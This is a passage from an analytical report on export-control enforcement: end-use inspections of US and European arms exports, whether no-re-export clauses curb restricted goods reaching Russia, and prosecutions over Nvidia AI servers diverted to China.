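Missile containers carry seals. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals during an inventory and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. Another inventory showed that some night vision devices were missing.

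DSCA also sends its own teams to assess the embassy staff and the host country. The embassy tells the host about the visit after DSCA publishes its annual schedule, and DSCA selects the items to inspect about 90 days ahead. This notice makes it easier for a host to retrieve weapons it has lent to an unauthorized unit, but a check of serial numbers would still show that a sold missile was missing. DSCA can order a more urgent inspection if it has intelligence about a possible violation, but the team must still follow the formalities of foreign travel.

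### Inspections in wartime

These procedures work worst in wars, when weapons move constantly and inspectors often cannot follow. *Pentagon watchdog raps delinquent tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (Breaking Defense, 2024) reports that in June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in specially monitored items in Ukraine, or 59% by value. Those items were not necessarily missing, but officials lacked the required records to tell whether they were.

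In Israel, records of exported weapons got worse after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Noury (2025), in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*, reports on a Pentagon audit that found records for only 44% of the specially monitored items in November 2024, down from 69% before the war. Between October 2023 and April 2024, officials failed to track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, largely because Israeli forces had already sent much of the equipment into operations. The auditors also blamed a shortage of staff.

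Some lapses have causes other than war. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that embassy staff had not correctly carried out and documented inventories, security inspections and quarterly checks in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Uruguay in fiscal years 2018–2022. The Intercept (2025) reports that later reviews found marked improvement in Ukraine after the Pentagon added staff and expanded its checks. Having more inspectors evidently helps even in very bad conditions.

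In 2022 DSCA changed its rules so that a government at war could do some of the counting itself. American officials record every serial number before the weapons enter the war zone. After that, if DSCA agrees, the recipient can send barcode scans, inventory lists, receipts from units in the field, and reports of losses and weapons fired. The database marks these items as "Observed by Partner Nation".

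The evidence that the recipient has kept its promise now comes from the recipient itself. Self-reporting is better than having no records, and a false report is harder to write when it must account for each serial number on a known list. GAO found in 2024 that the Defense Department had not formally assessed how well the arrangement worked.

Monitors can also lose track of weapons when the holders follow the re-export rules and ask permission before transferring them. By August 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the State Department had authorized other countries to pass American-made equipment to Ukraine 217 times, taking 12 days on average to decide. Many of the transfers included Stinger or Javelin missiles, which require enhanced monitoring, but the Pentagon officials responsible for counting these missiles often did not know about the transfers.

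### What an inspector can see

Even a well-staffed inspection answers some questions much better than others.

| Question | What an inspection can show |
|---|---|
| Is the weapon there today? | Yes or no, by serial number |
| Has anyone opened or altered it? | Often, from the seal and a closer examination |
| Is the storage secure? | Yes or no, on the day |
| What happened to items that are gone? | Little beyond the holder's own account |
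| Where has the weapon been since the last visit? | Only if it left traces, such as unit markings or a logbook |
| What did the holder use it for? | Rarely anything |
| What will the holder do with it next? | Nothing directly |

Weapons that the buyer uses up are especially hard to monitor. Suppose an army buys 100 anti-tank missiles and reports that it has fired 40 in training. The inspector counts 60 containers with unbroken seals, and every serial number matches. The inspector would find the same thing if the army had fired 30 and sold ten. Only evidence from outside the depot can distinguish the two cases, such as a missile found in a war zone and traced by its serial number.

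Misuse by the rightful holder is even harder to detect, because all the equipment may be accounted for. GAO reported in 2022 that Golden Sentry, the Defense Department's end-use monitoring program, was not designed to detect whether recipients used equipment for unauthorized purposes. GAO's *Northern Triangle* includes an allegation that Guatemalan officials had used Jeeps supplied by the Pentagon to intimidate diplomats. An inspection of the motor pool would have accounted for the Jeeps without showing how they had been used. GAO recommended that the department evaluate whether the program gave reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment only as authorized. Two years later, the department said it was working with the State Department on a study.

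An inspection therefore tests fairly well whether the buyer has kept its promise not to pass the weapons on, at least for durable items with serial numbers, but it hardly tests whether the buyer has kept its promise about how they are used. A better checklist would not change this much, because checking use requires someone to watch the weapons being used or to collect evidence from the people they were used on.

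### Inspections by European states

European governments carry out far fewer inspections. Switzerland has had a legal basis for them since 2012, when it revised its rules after the affair of the donated hand grenades. The recipient's declaration can now include consent to a Swiss visit. Germany followed in 2015 with a pilot program for small arms and certain other firearms delivered to state buyers outside the EU, NATO and a few countries treated like NATO members. German officials made their first visit in 2017, in India. Spain created a legal power to verify exports in 2020. Swiss and German inspectors make only a handful of visits a year, while Golden Sentry requires annual inventories in every country holding specially monitored weapons.

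The early German visits found the weapons in place. In Lebanon in 2018, Swiss inspectors could verify only nine of the 40 assault rifles and submachine guns that Switzerland had delivered two years earlier. Although they could not prove what had become of the other 31, the Swiss government stopped approving arms exports to Lebanon.

A small program can therefore work if the government acts on what it finds. Rifles suit inspection because they last for decades and have serial numbers. The Lebanese case also shows the advantage of including the right to inspect in the original declaration, because a foreign official has no right to enter an army depot without the buyer's consent.

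The revised EU arms export rules of 2025 let each member state decide whether to ask buyers to consent to inspections. Some governments are reluctant to ask because they fear offending a buyer by implying that its word is not enough, or losing the order to a competitor that makes no such demand. Small exporting states also lack the embassy staff for regular visits. The fear of losing orders has some basis, since Switzerland's customers objected strongly to its re-export terms. But the risk would be smaller if all member states asked for the same right, because a buyer could then no longer avoid inspections by buying from another member state.

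### What follows a reported violation

GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (September 2025) is the fullest account so far of what the American government does after it hears of a possible breach. It covers weapons and services that one government provides to another. The Defense Department is supposed to immediately report possible violations to the State Department, which investigates.

As of February 2025, DSCA was tracking 158 incidents, most of them reported since 2019. State Department officials said they learned of violations mainly through monitoring by embassy staff. The tracker attributes others to different sources:

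- Recipient governments reported 15 incidents themselves, involving losses, poor storage or modified weapons.
- News organizations and social media brought 12 to light.
- DSCA's visiting teams found four.
- US officials learned of two through intelligence.

The figure of 158 reflects what was reported more than how many violations occurred. GAO found three incidents that had gone straight to the State Department and never entered the tracker. Embassy staff in four countries said that if they found a problem such as the wrong lock on a storage door, they might ask the host country to fix it before reporting it. That is reasonable for a small problem, but a Defense Department official also said that staff might not report unsecured night vision devices for fear of disturbing relations with the host country. The State Department had never told staff which incidents to report, and its own officials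 disagreed on whether a hole in a fence counted.

For most of the 158 incidents, the tracker does not contain a clear result:

| What the tracker contains about the State Department's investigation | Open | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear finding | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Some information, but no clear finding | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Nothing | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| All incidents | 53 | 105 | 158 |

Only about a fifth of the incidents therefore had a clear finding, and 23 of the 53 open ones had been reported to the State Department more than three years earlier. The records may understate the department's work, because officials had confirmed two violations without updating the tracker. But when GAO chose 12 incidents and asked for the files, the department could document findings or actions for only two. Its officials had to search old emails for the rest, and said they did not write up findings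 in most completed investigations.

Some of the neglected incidents were serious. In April 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker contained the missile's serial number, so an investigator could have started by finding out who had received it. The case was closed in 2024, and the responsible official told GAO that he had not investigated it. Another official could not remember a 2020 report that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organization, although that case was still open.

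GAO traced these failures to the lack of a set procedure. The department had no required steps or deadlines for investigations, and its manual did not assign them to any office. An office in the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs had handled them since about 2019, but its staff said that other duties left them little time. The same office oversees government arms sales. GAO did not criticize this dual role, which resembles that of the trade officers who inspect gun dealers. Officials whose main job is to maintain an arms relationship have little reason to hurry an investigation that could interrupt it.

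Congress can act only on violations it hears about. The law requires the department to report promptly any substantial violation that "may have occurred", and to report every unauthorized transfer that has occurred. Since 2019 the department has reported three incidents. In one, the recipient had not properly secured American equipment, and officials briefed Congress informally. The other two were in one country, where a hostile armed group was operating American vehicles. The department took 30 weeks to reach a decision on the second of these and send the report.

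The department could not show that it had considered whether to report the other cases. Many of them may have been trivial or unfounded, so it did not necessarily break the law in those cases. It also could not confirm that it had told Congress about five apparently unauthorized transfers listed in the tracker. Its officials said they usually waited until they had confirmed a violation before considering a report, although the law calls for reporting substantial violations that may have occurred. This practice can keep Congress uninformed for years if investigations stay open that long.

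By law, a recipient that commits a substantial violation loses its eligibility for further weapons until the president determines that the violation has stopped and receives assurances that it will not recur. The president can let some sales continue by certifying that a cutoff would seriously harm American security. The department judged that none of the three reported violations was substantial, so the penalty did not apply. It did act informally in at least one confirmed case of unauthorized transfer, when it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars.

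Such consequences appear to be rare. While the 12 incidents in GAO's sample were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries involved. There may have been good reasons for those sales, and a minor breach, such as a poorly guarded storeroom, should not end an alliance. But embassy officials are supposed to consider a country's record before a new sale, and they could hardly do so when the department had not written it down. Some embassy staff who heard nothing back assumed that investigators had found no violation.

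The State Department agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, which call for it to define what embassies should report and how soon, set steps and deadlines for investigations, assign the responsibility in its manual, record its findings, share them with the Defense Department, and write a procedure for deciding what to tell Congress. In 2023 the department introduced a similar process for reports that American weapons had harmed civilians, so it can design one. But it had also promised a tracking system of its own after a GAO recommendation in 2022, and in 2025 its officials said other work had delayed that system.

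## Do no-re-export rules keep restricted goods from reaching Russia through third countries?

Inspections show only what happened to particular shipments, so economists use trade statistics to estimate how much of a restricted product Russia obtains in total. Russia's imports of the 50 common high priority items have fallen a great deal since 2022. It is much harder to tell which measures caused the fall, and whether Article 12g, the EU rule that requires exporters' contracts to ban re-export to Russia, contributed.

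### Two sets of customs records

A detour leaves records in two places, because the transit country reports what it imports and what it exports. To find out whether European machine tools reach Russia through Kazakhstan, an analyst would go through these steps:

1. Pick the product by its six-digit customs code, which most countries share.
2. Compare EU exports of the product to Russia before and after the invasion of February 2022.
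3. Compare Kazakhstan's imports of the product from the EU over the same years.
4. Compare Kazakhstan's exports of the product to Russia.

If direct exports collapse while the other two flows rise, and nothing in Kazakhstan's own economy explains the rise, rerouting is the likely reason.

In August 2024 Atradius, a trade credit insurer, published a comparison of this kind for Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which it groups as Central Asia. "Western" here means the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

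| Goods | Western exports to Central Asia, 2021 | Same, 2023 | Central Asian exports to Russia, 2021 | Same, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | $10 million | $26 million | Under $1 million | $43 million |
| Computer-controlled machine tools and parts | $7 million | $51 million | $1 million | $28 million |
| All common high priority items | $376 million | $867 million | $69 million | $402 million |

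These countries have hardly any chip industry, so nearly all the integrated circuits they sent to Russia in 2023 must have come from elsewhere. They sold Russia $43 million worth but bought only $26 million worth from Western countries. Traders may have charged a large markup, sold stock from the year before, or bought some of the chips in China. The figures make rerouting very likely, but we can't tell from them how many of the chips were Western.

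### What the records miss

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so analysts now rely on what other countries report to UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database. Some of the most important countries report late or not at all. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly study by the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, lists the gaps. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of Russia's high priority imports in 2023, publishes no figures by product. Kazakhstan's series stopped in February 2024. Thailand's stopped a year later, in the month its recorded exports to Russia peaked at $32 million.

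The countries that do report account for 97–98% of Russia's imports of all kinds, but the data may still miss sensitive trade in particular, because a government that fears sanctions has a reason to hide it. Comparisons with leaked or purchased Russian customs records, which were fairly complete until 2023, also suggest that China and Hong Kong underreport.

Relabeling breaks the link between the records of goods entering a third country and the records of goods leaving it. B4Ukraine's *EU Technology Trade Sanctions on Russia*, a report by a coalition of campaign groups, describes controlled machinery that left the EU for Turkey under the codes of uncontrolled goods. It then went to Russia under its true codes, to a company owned by the EU exporter. Someone comparing Turkish imports and exports code by code would find machinery going to Russia that did not appear to have come from Europe.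 However, Atradius considers the evidence for relabeling in general not very strong.

Other goods never reach the transit country. A truck bound for Kyrgyzstan on paper can cross into Russia and unload there. The EU then records an export to Kyrgyzstan, Kyrgyzstan records no import, and nobody records an export to Russia. Analysts look for this by dividing a country's reported imports by the exports other countries report sending to it. If the ratio falls, goods may be going missing on the way. Atradius found signs of this for Kyrgyzstan but not for the other countries it studied.

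Rising prices also distort the comparison, because the databases record value more consistently than quantity. Earlier KSE research, cited by Atradius, found that between 2021 and 2023 the prices Russia paid for chips from the American makers Analog Devices and Texas Instruments rose to 2.2 and 2.6 times their former level, respectively. If Russia pays more per chip, the fall in value understates the fall in the number of chips.

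In the July edition of the tracker, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, measure this as a premium:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay) − 1.

The premium on goods from China reached about 300% in 2025, so Russia was paying roughly four times as much as China's other customers. Export controls may not explain all of this gap. Russia already paid a premium in 2021, perhaps because its firms ordered better versions of the same product. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have declined recently. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend heavily on how they treat outliers and combine unlike products.

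Finally, some hubs import so much that re-exports to Russia are hard to detect in their import figures. In 2023, China and Hong Kong together imported $80 billion of high priority items from Western countries and exported $6.1 billion of items on the same list to Russia. Even if all of those exports had been re-exported Western goods, they would hardly have affected China's import figures.

### What still reaches Russia

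With those gaps in mind, the April 2026 tracker finds that the value of Russia's reported imports of high-priority items was down by more than half for an extended period, and the volume was probably down by more. The July edition confirms that volumes fell steeply. Direct deliveries from countries that impose export controls have almost stopped. China's share has risen from 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

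Atradius's totals show a smaller drop of one third, from $10.8 billion in 2021 to $7.2 billion in 2023. The estimates may differ because they cover different periods, as imports fell furthest right after the invasion, or because the data were later revised. Both show Russia getting less of these goods even though the war has increased its arms industry's need for them.

The averages conceal large differences between products:

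- **Integrated circuits.** Russia had bought most of these from the Netherlands, and apparently stockpiled them before the invasion, when monthly imports tripled to $63 million. Hong Kong is now the largest source, but it has not replaced even the Dutch volume. Risinger and colleagues think it likely that some of its deliveries are Western chips resold at a markup.
- **Bearings, optical parts and similar components.** Imports have probably declined little, because Russia found new suppliers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand.
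- **Computer-controlled machine tools.** This is the only group whose imports have grown. Russia used to buy the great majority from Western makers and now depends on Chinese ones, at a premium of nearly 300%.

The milling machine in the earlier example belongs to the last group. A Russian arms plant that can't get a German machine today will probably pay a high price for a Chinese one, which may be of lower quality. A re-export clause can't prevent that sale, because the Chinese maker hasn't agreed to one.

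Western components still turn up regularly in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine. Trade statistics are a poor measure of how many, because they record the country that dispatched a product, not the company that made it. An American-designed chip shipped from a factory or warehouse in China counts as a Chinese export.

### Substitution or rerouting?

Economists disagree about how much of the replacement trade consists of Western goods rerouted through third countries. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito 2026), a discussion paper for the Japanese research institute RIETI, reports limited evidence for this "roundabout trade". The paper covers trade from 2019 to 2024 in all EU-sanctioned goods with possible military uses, a much longer list than the 50 high priority items.

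Ito first estimates each leg of the trade separately. The embargo cut EU exports of these goods to Russia by 73%, and of high priority items by 93%. Exports to Russia from countries on the Caspian Sea rose by 63%, while EU exports to those countries rose by only around 6%, an estimate that is weakly significant. Ito finds little sign that EU exports of sanctioned goods to Turkey and India rose relative to those to other destinations, although both countries sold Russia far more of these goods.

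The paper then links the two legs, product by product. In simplified form, the equation is

ln *X* = *a* + *b* ln *M* + *c* (*R* × ln *M*) + controls,

where *M* is the transit country's imports of a product from one supplier and *X* is its exports of the same product to one buyer. *R* equals 1 only when the supplier is in the EU, the buyer is Russia, the product is under sanctions and the year is 2022 or later. Otherwise it equals 0. The coefficient *c* therefore captures any extra connection between buying from Europe and selling to Russia after the embargo began.

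Ito's estimates of *c* are mostly between 0.02 and 0.03, so a 10% rise in a country's imports from the EU goes with a 0.2% to 0.3% rise in its exports to Russia. The estimates for high priority items are higher in Turkey (0.08) and India (0.09), but still small. Atradius puts Turkey's imports of these items from Western countries at $5.2 billion in 2023 and its exports of them to Russia at $253 million. Taken at face value, Ito's Turkish estimate would mean that an extra $52 million of imports led to about $200,000 of extra exports to Russia.

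Earlier studies found more rerouting through third countries. Ito highlights a 2025 paper by Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, which found that trade through intermediaries made up for a non-trivial part of the lost direct exports. Atradius called the evidence of circumvention through Central Asia convincing.

| Study | Last year of data | Transit countries | How it tests for rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
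| Atradius | 2023 | China, Hong Kong, Turkey and five countries it calls Central Asia | Compares imports and exports side by side |
| Ito | 2024 | Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, China, India, Turkey | Links imports and exports of each product statistically |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | 2025 | Mainly Russia's customs union partners, such as Kazakhstan | Looks for Western exports that moved from Russia to its neighbors |

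Part of the disagreement is about how much rerouted trade counts as a lot. In Atradius's figures, annual exports of high priority items to Russia from Central Asia and Turkey grew by about $550 million between 2021 and 2023, to more than six times the 2021 level. But Western countries' direct exports of these items fell by about $4.5 billion, so even if every additional item had been Western, this route would have replaced only 12% of the loss. Hong Kong and the Emirates would add to that, by an amount nobody can work out from public data.

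Ito's linked test also leaves out Kyrgyzstan, Armenia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, all of which appear in accounts of evasion. Its statistical controls make it less sensitive to new routes, because they compare each route mainly with its own past, and a route that opened after the invasion has no past to compare. On the other hand, the test could overstate re-exports of European goods. Its equation has no separate term for a general jump in sanctioned exports to Russia after 2022, so *c* may partly reflect Turkish or Kazakh goods that never came from Europe.

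Risinger and Hilgenstock also find little evidence of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union. The main exception is network equipment, which Sweden, the United States and Latvia began sending to Kazakhstan and its neighbors in much larger amounts, although the Netherlands, Russia's main supplier before the war, did not.

Most of the imports Russia has regained are therefore probably substitutes from Chinese producers. A smaller share is rerouted through third countries, and this rerouting is concentrated in certain products and countries. It is the only part of the trade that a no-re-export clause could stop.

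### What did Article 12g add?

Exports to Russia were already falling before Article 12g required any exporter to include a no-re-export clause. Direct EU exports collapsed in 2022, and according to Atradius, Central Asian exports to Russia were falling during 2023. Other measures came into force at almost the same time as this requirement.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The EU gives itself the power to ban exports of sensitive goods to a non-EU country that lets them through to Russia |
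| December 2023 | The EU adopts Article 12g; the United States authorizes sanctions on foreign banks that serve Russia's arms industry |
| February 2024 | Western governments add machine tools to the high priority list |
| March 2024 | New contracts must contain the clause |
| June 2024 | EU companies must use their best efforts to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining sanctions |
| December 2024 | The transition period for older contracts ends; exporters must assess the risk of diversion |

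If exports from a transit country fell in the spring of 2024, monthly totals can't show whether the clause deterred a distributor, a bank refused a payment, or a customs officer held up a truck. Comparing goods that need the clause with similar goods that don't, or buyers in ordinary countries with buyers in the exempt partner countries, wouldn't isolate the clause's effect either, because customs services and the US Treasury concentrated on the same goods and countries.

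The clause was also a limited change. According to the European Commission, many EU companies already put such terms in their contracts, and Article 12g turned this good practice into a legal requirement. The companies that added the clause only because the law required it were presumably the least interested in enforcing it. And where the exporter owns the Russian customer, as in the Turkish example, both parties to the contract want the goods to reach Russia.

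There appears to be no publicly reported judgment or fine under Article 12g, so court records don't show whether it works either. The reported cases concern the export bans themselves. Duane Morris' *Individual Fined C. €4.7m For Sanctioned Luxury Car Exports To Russia* (2026) reports that Poland fined an entrepreneur 20 million złoty, about €4.7 million, for exporting luxury cars to Russia in 2023. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, describes a German businessman who received five years in prison for sending 71 expensive vehicles to Russia through third countries. Article 12g doesn't cover cars, so neither case could have tested it.

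The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the clause has failed. According to Clifford Chance, exporters must be able to prove to the authorities on request that they have the required terms in place, and an official who finds a contract in order has nothing to announce. An exporter that drops a distributor or collects a penalty will probably do so quietly. Still, the clause would deter buyers more if they had heard of someone facing consequences for ignoring it, and apparently they have not.

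Under the EU's rules on tanker sales, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), a seller that has screened the parties, obtained the contractual ban on resale to Russia and acted in good faith should not be liable if the buyer breaks that ban. This is fair to the seller, but it also means that the seller faces no legal penalty if the ship later joins Russia's fleet. The liable party is then a foreign company, which may be hard to pursue.

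### A warning to India's banks

In an average month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of certain electronics from India, including discrete components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Purchases rose sharply in early 2024, reaching $69 million in June and $137 million in August, when only China sold Russia more. In September they fell 95% to $7 million.

Risinger and colleagues link the collapse to a letter that Wally Adeyemo, then US deputy treasury secretary, reportedly sent to the Indian Banks' Association in July. In it, he hinted at sanctions on banks that handled payments for sensitive goods going to Russia. The American order of December 2023 made that threat possible.

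The timing roughly fits, although trade kept growing for a month after the letter. Orders already paid for may explain the delay. The researchers also mention efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade as a lesser influence. The figures don't show whether Russia went without the goods or bought them elsewhere.

The surge took place in the same months that EU exporters had to start writing the clause into new contracts with Indian buyers. That doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise, because many of the goods may have been Indian or Chinese. But it illustrates how little a contract between a European exporter and its customer can do about other trade, whereas payments for goods of any origin have to go through a bank.

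Banks also have more to lose than small trading companies, which can give up a European supplier and reopen under another name. A large bank can't do without dollars, and it loses little business by refusing a few Russian customers. The EU has had similar results with banks it has sanctioned. Covington reports that in April 2026 the EU lifted its ban on dealing with five banks in China and Tajikistan after concluding that they had stopped the activities that led to the ban.

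General threats seem to work less well than specific ones. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium Russia pays China after the American order of December 2023. A rise would have suggested that sellers or banks saw a new risk.

### An export ban for Kyrgyzstan

In April 2026 the EU stopped relying on buyers' promises for two types of goods sold to Kyrgyzstan and prohibited exporting them without a license or an applicable exemption. One is machining centers for metal, which arms makers use to produce precise parts. The other is equipment that transmits or routes data, which is used for field communications and for sending data from drones.

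The Council based its decision on the same comparison of imports and exports that economists use. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan's imports of high priority items from the EU were almost 800% higher than before the war, and its exports of such items to Russia were 1,200% higher. The Article 12g clause was plainly not enough to stop this trade, although by January 2025 it had been required in new contracts for more than nine months and the transition period for older ones had just ended.

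The no-re-export rule may still have helped a little. Atradius calculated that Kyrgyz exports of these goods to Russia rose by 2,000% between 2021 and 2023, so the 2025 figure could represent a decline from the peak. But the two calculations may use different baselines, and American pressure on Central Asian banks could equally explain a decline.

The Council's other reason was that the EU's sanctions envoy had repeatedly asked the Kyrgyz authorities to stop the re-exports, and they had neither adopted nor enforced sufficient measures. The Council concluded that the risk of circumvention there was "systematic and persistent". A contract with the first buyer could not make up for the authorities' failure to stop the re-exports.

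An export ban moves enforcement back to Europe. An unlicensed shipment is illegal when it leaves the EU, so customs officers no longer have to trust a Kyrgyz buyer or find out what it did with the machine. However, an honest Kyrgyz workshop now has to wait for a license too, and exporters can still try to evade the ban by mislabeling the goods or naming a different destination.

Kyrgyzstan responded quickly to the ban. Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges EU to stop re-export schemes used to circumvent sanctions* reports that it decided to suspend 50 companies, and that Ukraine's sanctions envoy, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, took this as proof that the mechanism works. A Kyrgyz minister quoted in The Times of Central Asia's *Sanctions Compliance* said that 52 companies had ceased operations by October 20, another 57 were in compulsory liquidation, and state-owned banks had closed more than 240 accounts. These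 are the government's own figures, and they count companies and accounts rather than goods. Someone who has lost one trading company can register another, so only later trade data can show whether fewer machines are reaching Russia.

*EU imposes "anti-circumvention" sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia* (Thompson, 2026) describes Kyrgyzstan as a test case. The ban covers only two product codes, which is narrow for a test. Campaigners cited in Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026) want it to cover all key high priority items. Vlasiuk wants the EU to apply it to more countries. He points out that EU exports of computer-controlled machine tools have risen by more than 700% to Uzbekistan and nearly 480% to Kazakhstan since the invasion. Recorded shipments of European machine tools from Uzbekistan to Russia are much smaller, at just over €1.4 million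 in 2024 and 2025. That could mean most of the machines stayed in Uzbek factories, or that many never reached them.

So far the EU has preferred to target individual companies outside Russia. The European Commission says the July 2026 package added 27 entities outside Russia to the EU's list of those that support Russia's arms industry or help evade sanctions, and that more than half of them are in China and Hong Kong. Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that on November 23 the Commission proposed another package, which would also target countries that help Russia evade sanctions.

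## How did restricted AI chips reach China despite end-use assurances?

Customs data can show that goods probably took a detour. Criminal cases often show what the buyers promised and who was supposed to check, which customs data can't. Since November 2025, American prosecutors have charged several groups with sending restricted AI chips to China, or trying to, through companies that posed as the real buyers.

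The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, which developers use to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, exporters have needed an American license to send the advanced ones to China. Other companies build many of the GPUs into servers and sell them to distributors or cloud providers, so a chip may change hands several times before it is used. Until November 2026, a shipment to Malaysia or Singapore generally needed no license. BIS therefore did not review the sale in advance, and the seller had to decide whether to believe the buyer's assurance.

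### Super Micro

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers. On March 19, 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people associated with it. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, a board member and the head of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme:

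1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. The defendants and those executives prepared false records and messages that presented Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.
3. Super Micro delivered the servers to Company-1, usually through Taiwan.
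4. Company-1 disguised the shipments and sent them on to China. Nobody had a license for this.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that it lacked the capacity to store or use so many and that most of them went to China, according to passages quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Prosecutors gave a value for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth did.

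In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff inspected the sites where Company-1 was supposedly keeping the servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled the sites with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. The staff recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

In December the U.S. Commerce Department came to inspect, and Sun and a broker allegedly relabeled some of the same dummies and set them out again. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), citing the indictment, reports that Sun also made false statements to the officer. Prosecutors describe the display as an attempt to pass the inspection, but it may not have fooled anyone, and surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations.

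The August audit is the more troubling failure. Comparing serial numbers works fairly well for missiles, as in the Golden Sentry inspections, but a boxed server is easier to imitate, and its label is weak evidence of what is inside. The auditors could have learned much more by choosing a few servers themselves and switching them on.

The three defendants are in different positions:

- **Sun** pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. EconoTimes reports that his sentencing is set for September 2027 and that he must testify if prosecutors ask.
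- **Liaw** has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial.
- **Chang** is still at large.

Sun's plea leaves little doubt that there was a scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* that the alleged conduct, including the efforts to get around export control laws, broke its policies and compliance controls, and that it was cooperating with the government. It put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. In August, the company announced that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, but it gave few details (Fortune, 2026). It also dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules, according to *Super Micro Completes Probe, Clears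 Senior Management in Alleged Smuggling Scheme*.

The company's account fits the indictment, in which its compliance staff are among the people deceived. Still, under American law a seller is expected to look into warning signs, and it is a serious warning sign when a customer orders billions of dollars' worth of servers with nowhere to run them. The sales staff were best placed to notice. If the allegations are true, two of the most senior were arranging the orders, and the assurance was worthless because, as with Heckler & Koch's rifles, people on the seller's side had helped to produce it.

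### Other buyers, other promises

The remaining cases are smaller, and some of the assurances in them did not work.

| Case | What the seller or the authorities were told | Whose check failed or held | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Company-1 was the end user | Super Micro's order approval and August audit failed | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | The servers were not going to China; later, a Thai company was the end user | The server seller and the chipmaker had doubts, and neither sale went through | Charged in March 2026 |
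| Janford Realtor | A false destination | The alleged supplier was part of the scheme; law enforcement stopped two of four exports | Charged in November 2025 |

In the second case, described in the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for a Thai company. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" that the servers were not destined for China. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order. During a compliance review that month, he asked the server company to copy two associates on its emails. The company replied that one of them ran a firm based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody at the Thai company was being copied.

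The maker of the chips then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not, and the sale fell through. In April, English tried to order another 500 servers from the same seller for a second Thai company, and signed an End User Certification naming it as the user. That deal failed too. English could evidently produce a new certificate whenever he needed one. The first order was stopped because people at two companies that were not part of the plan looked for the customer named in the paperwork.

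The Janford case shows why suppliers do not always question suspicious buyers. Janford Realtor was a Florida company that, despite its name, never took part in a property deal. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), its owners used it to buy GPUs, and 400 older A100 chips reached China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. One of the four people charged ran the Alabama electronics company that supplied the GPUs. If the charge is true, the head of the supplier was part of the scheme and had no reason to ask why a real estate company wanted AI chips.

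In a Los Angeles case, the papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left the United States. Prosecutors pointed out that neither destination required a license at the time, EconoTimes reports. A false destination was therefore enough to avoid any government review. In Houston, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that does not exist. A company called Hao Global has reached a plea deal, and Epoch AI notes that on the deal's account 1,776 H100 chips probably reached China. (The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023.)

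The newest cases are at an early stage, and courts have not yet tested the accusations. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

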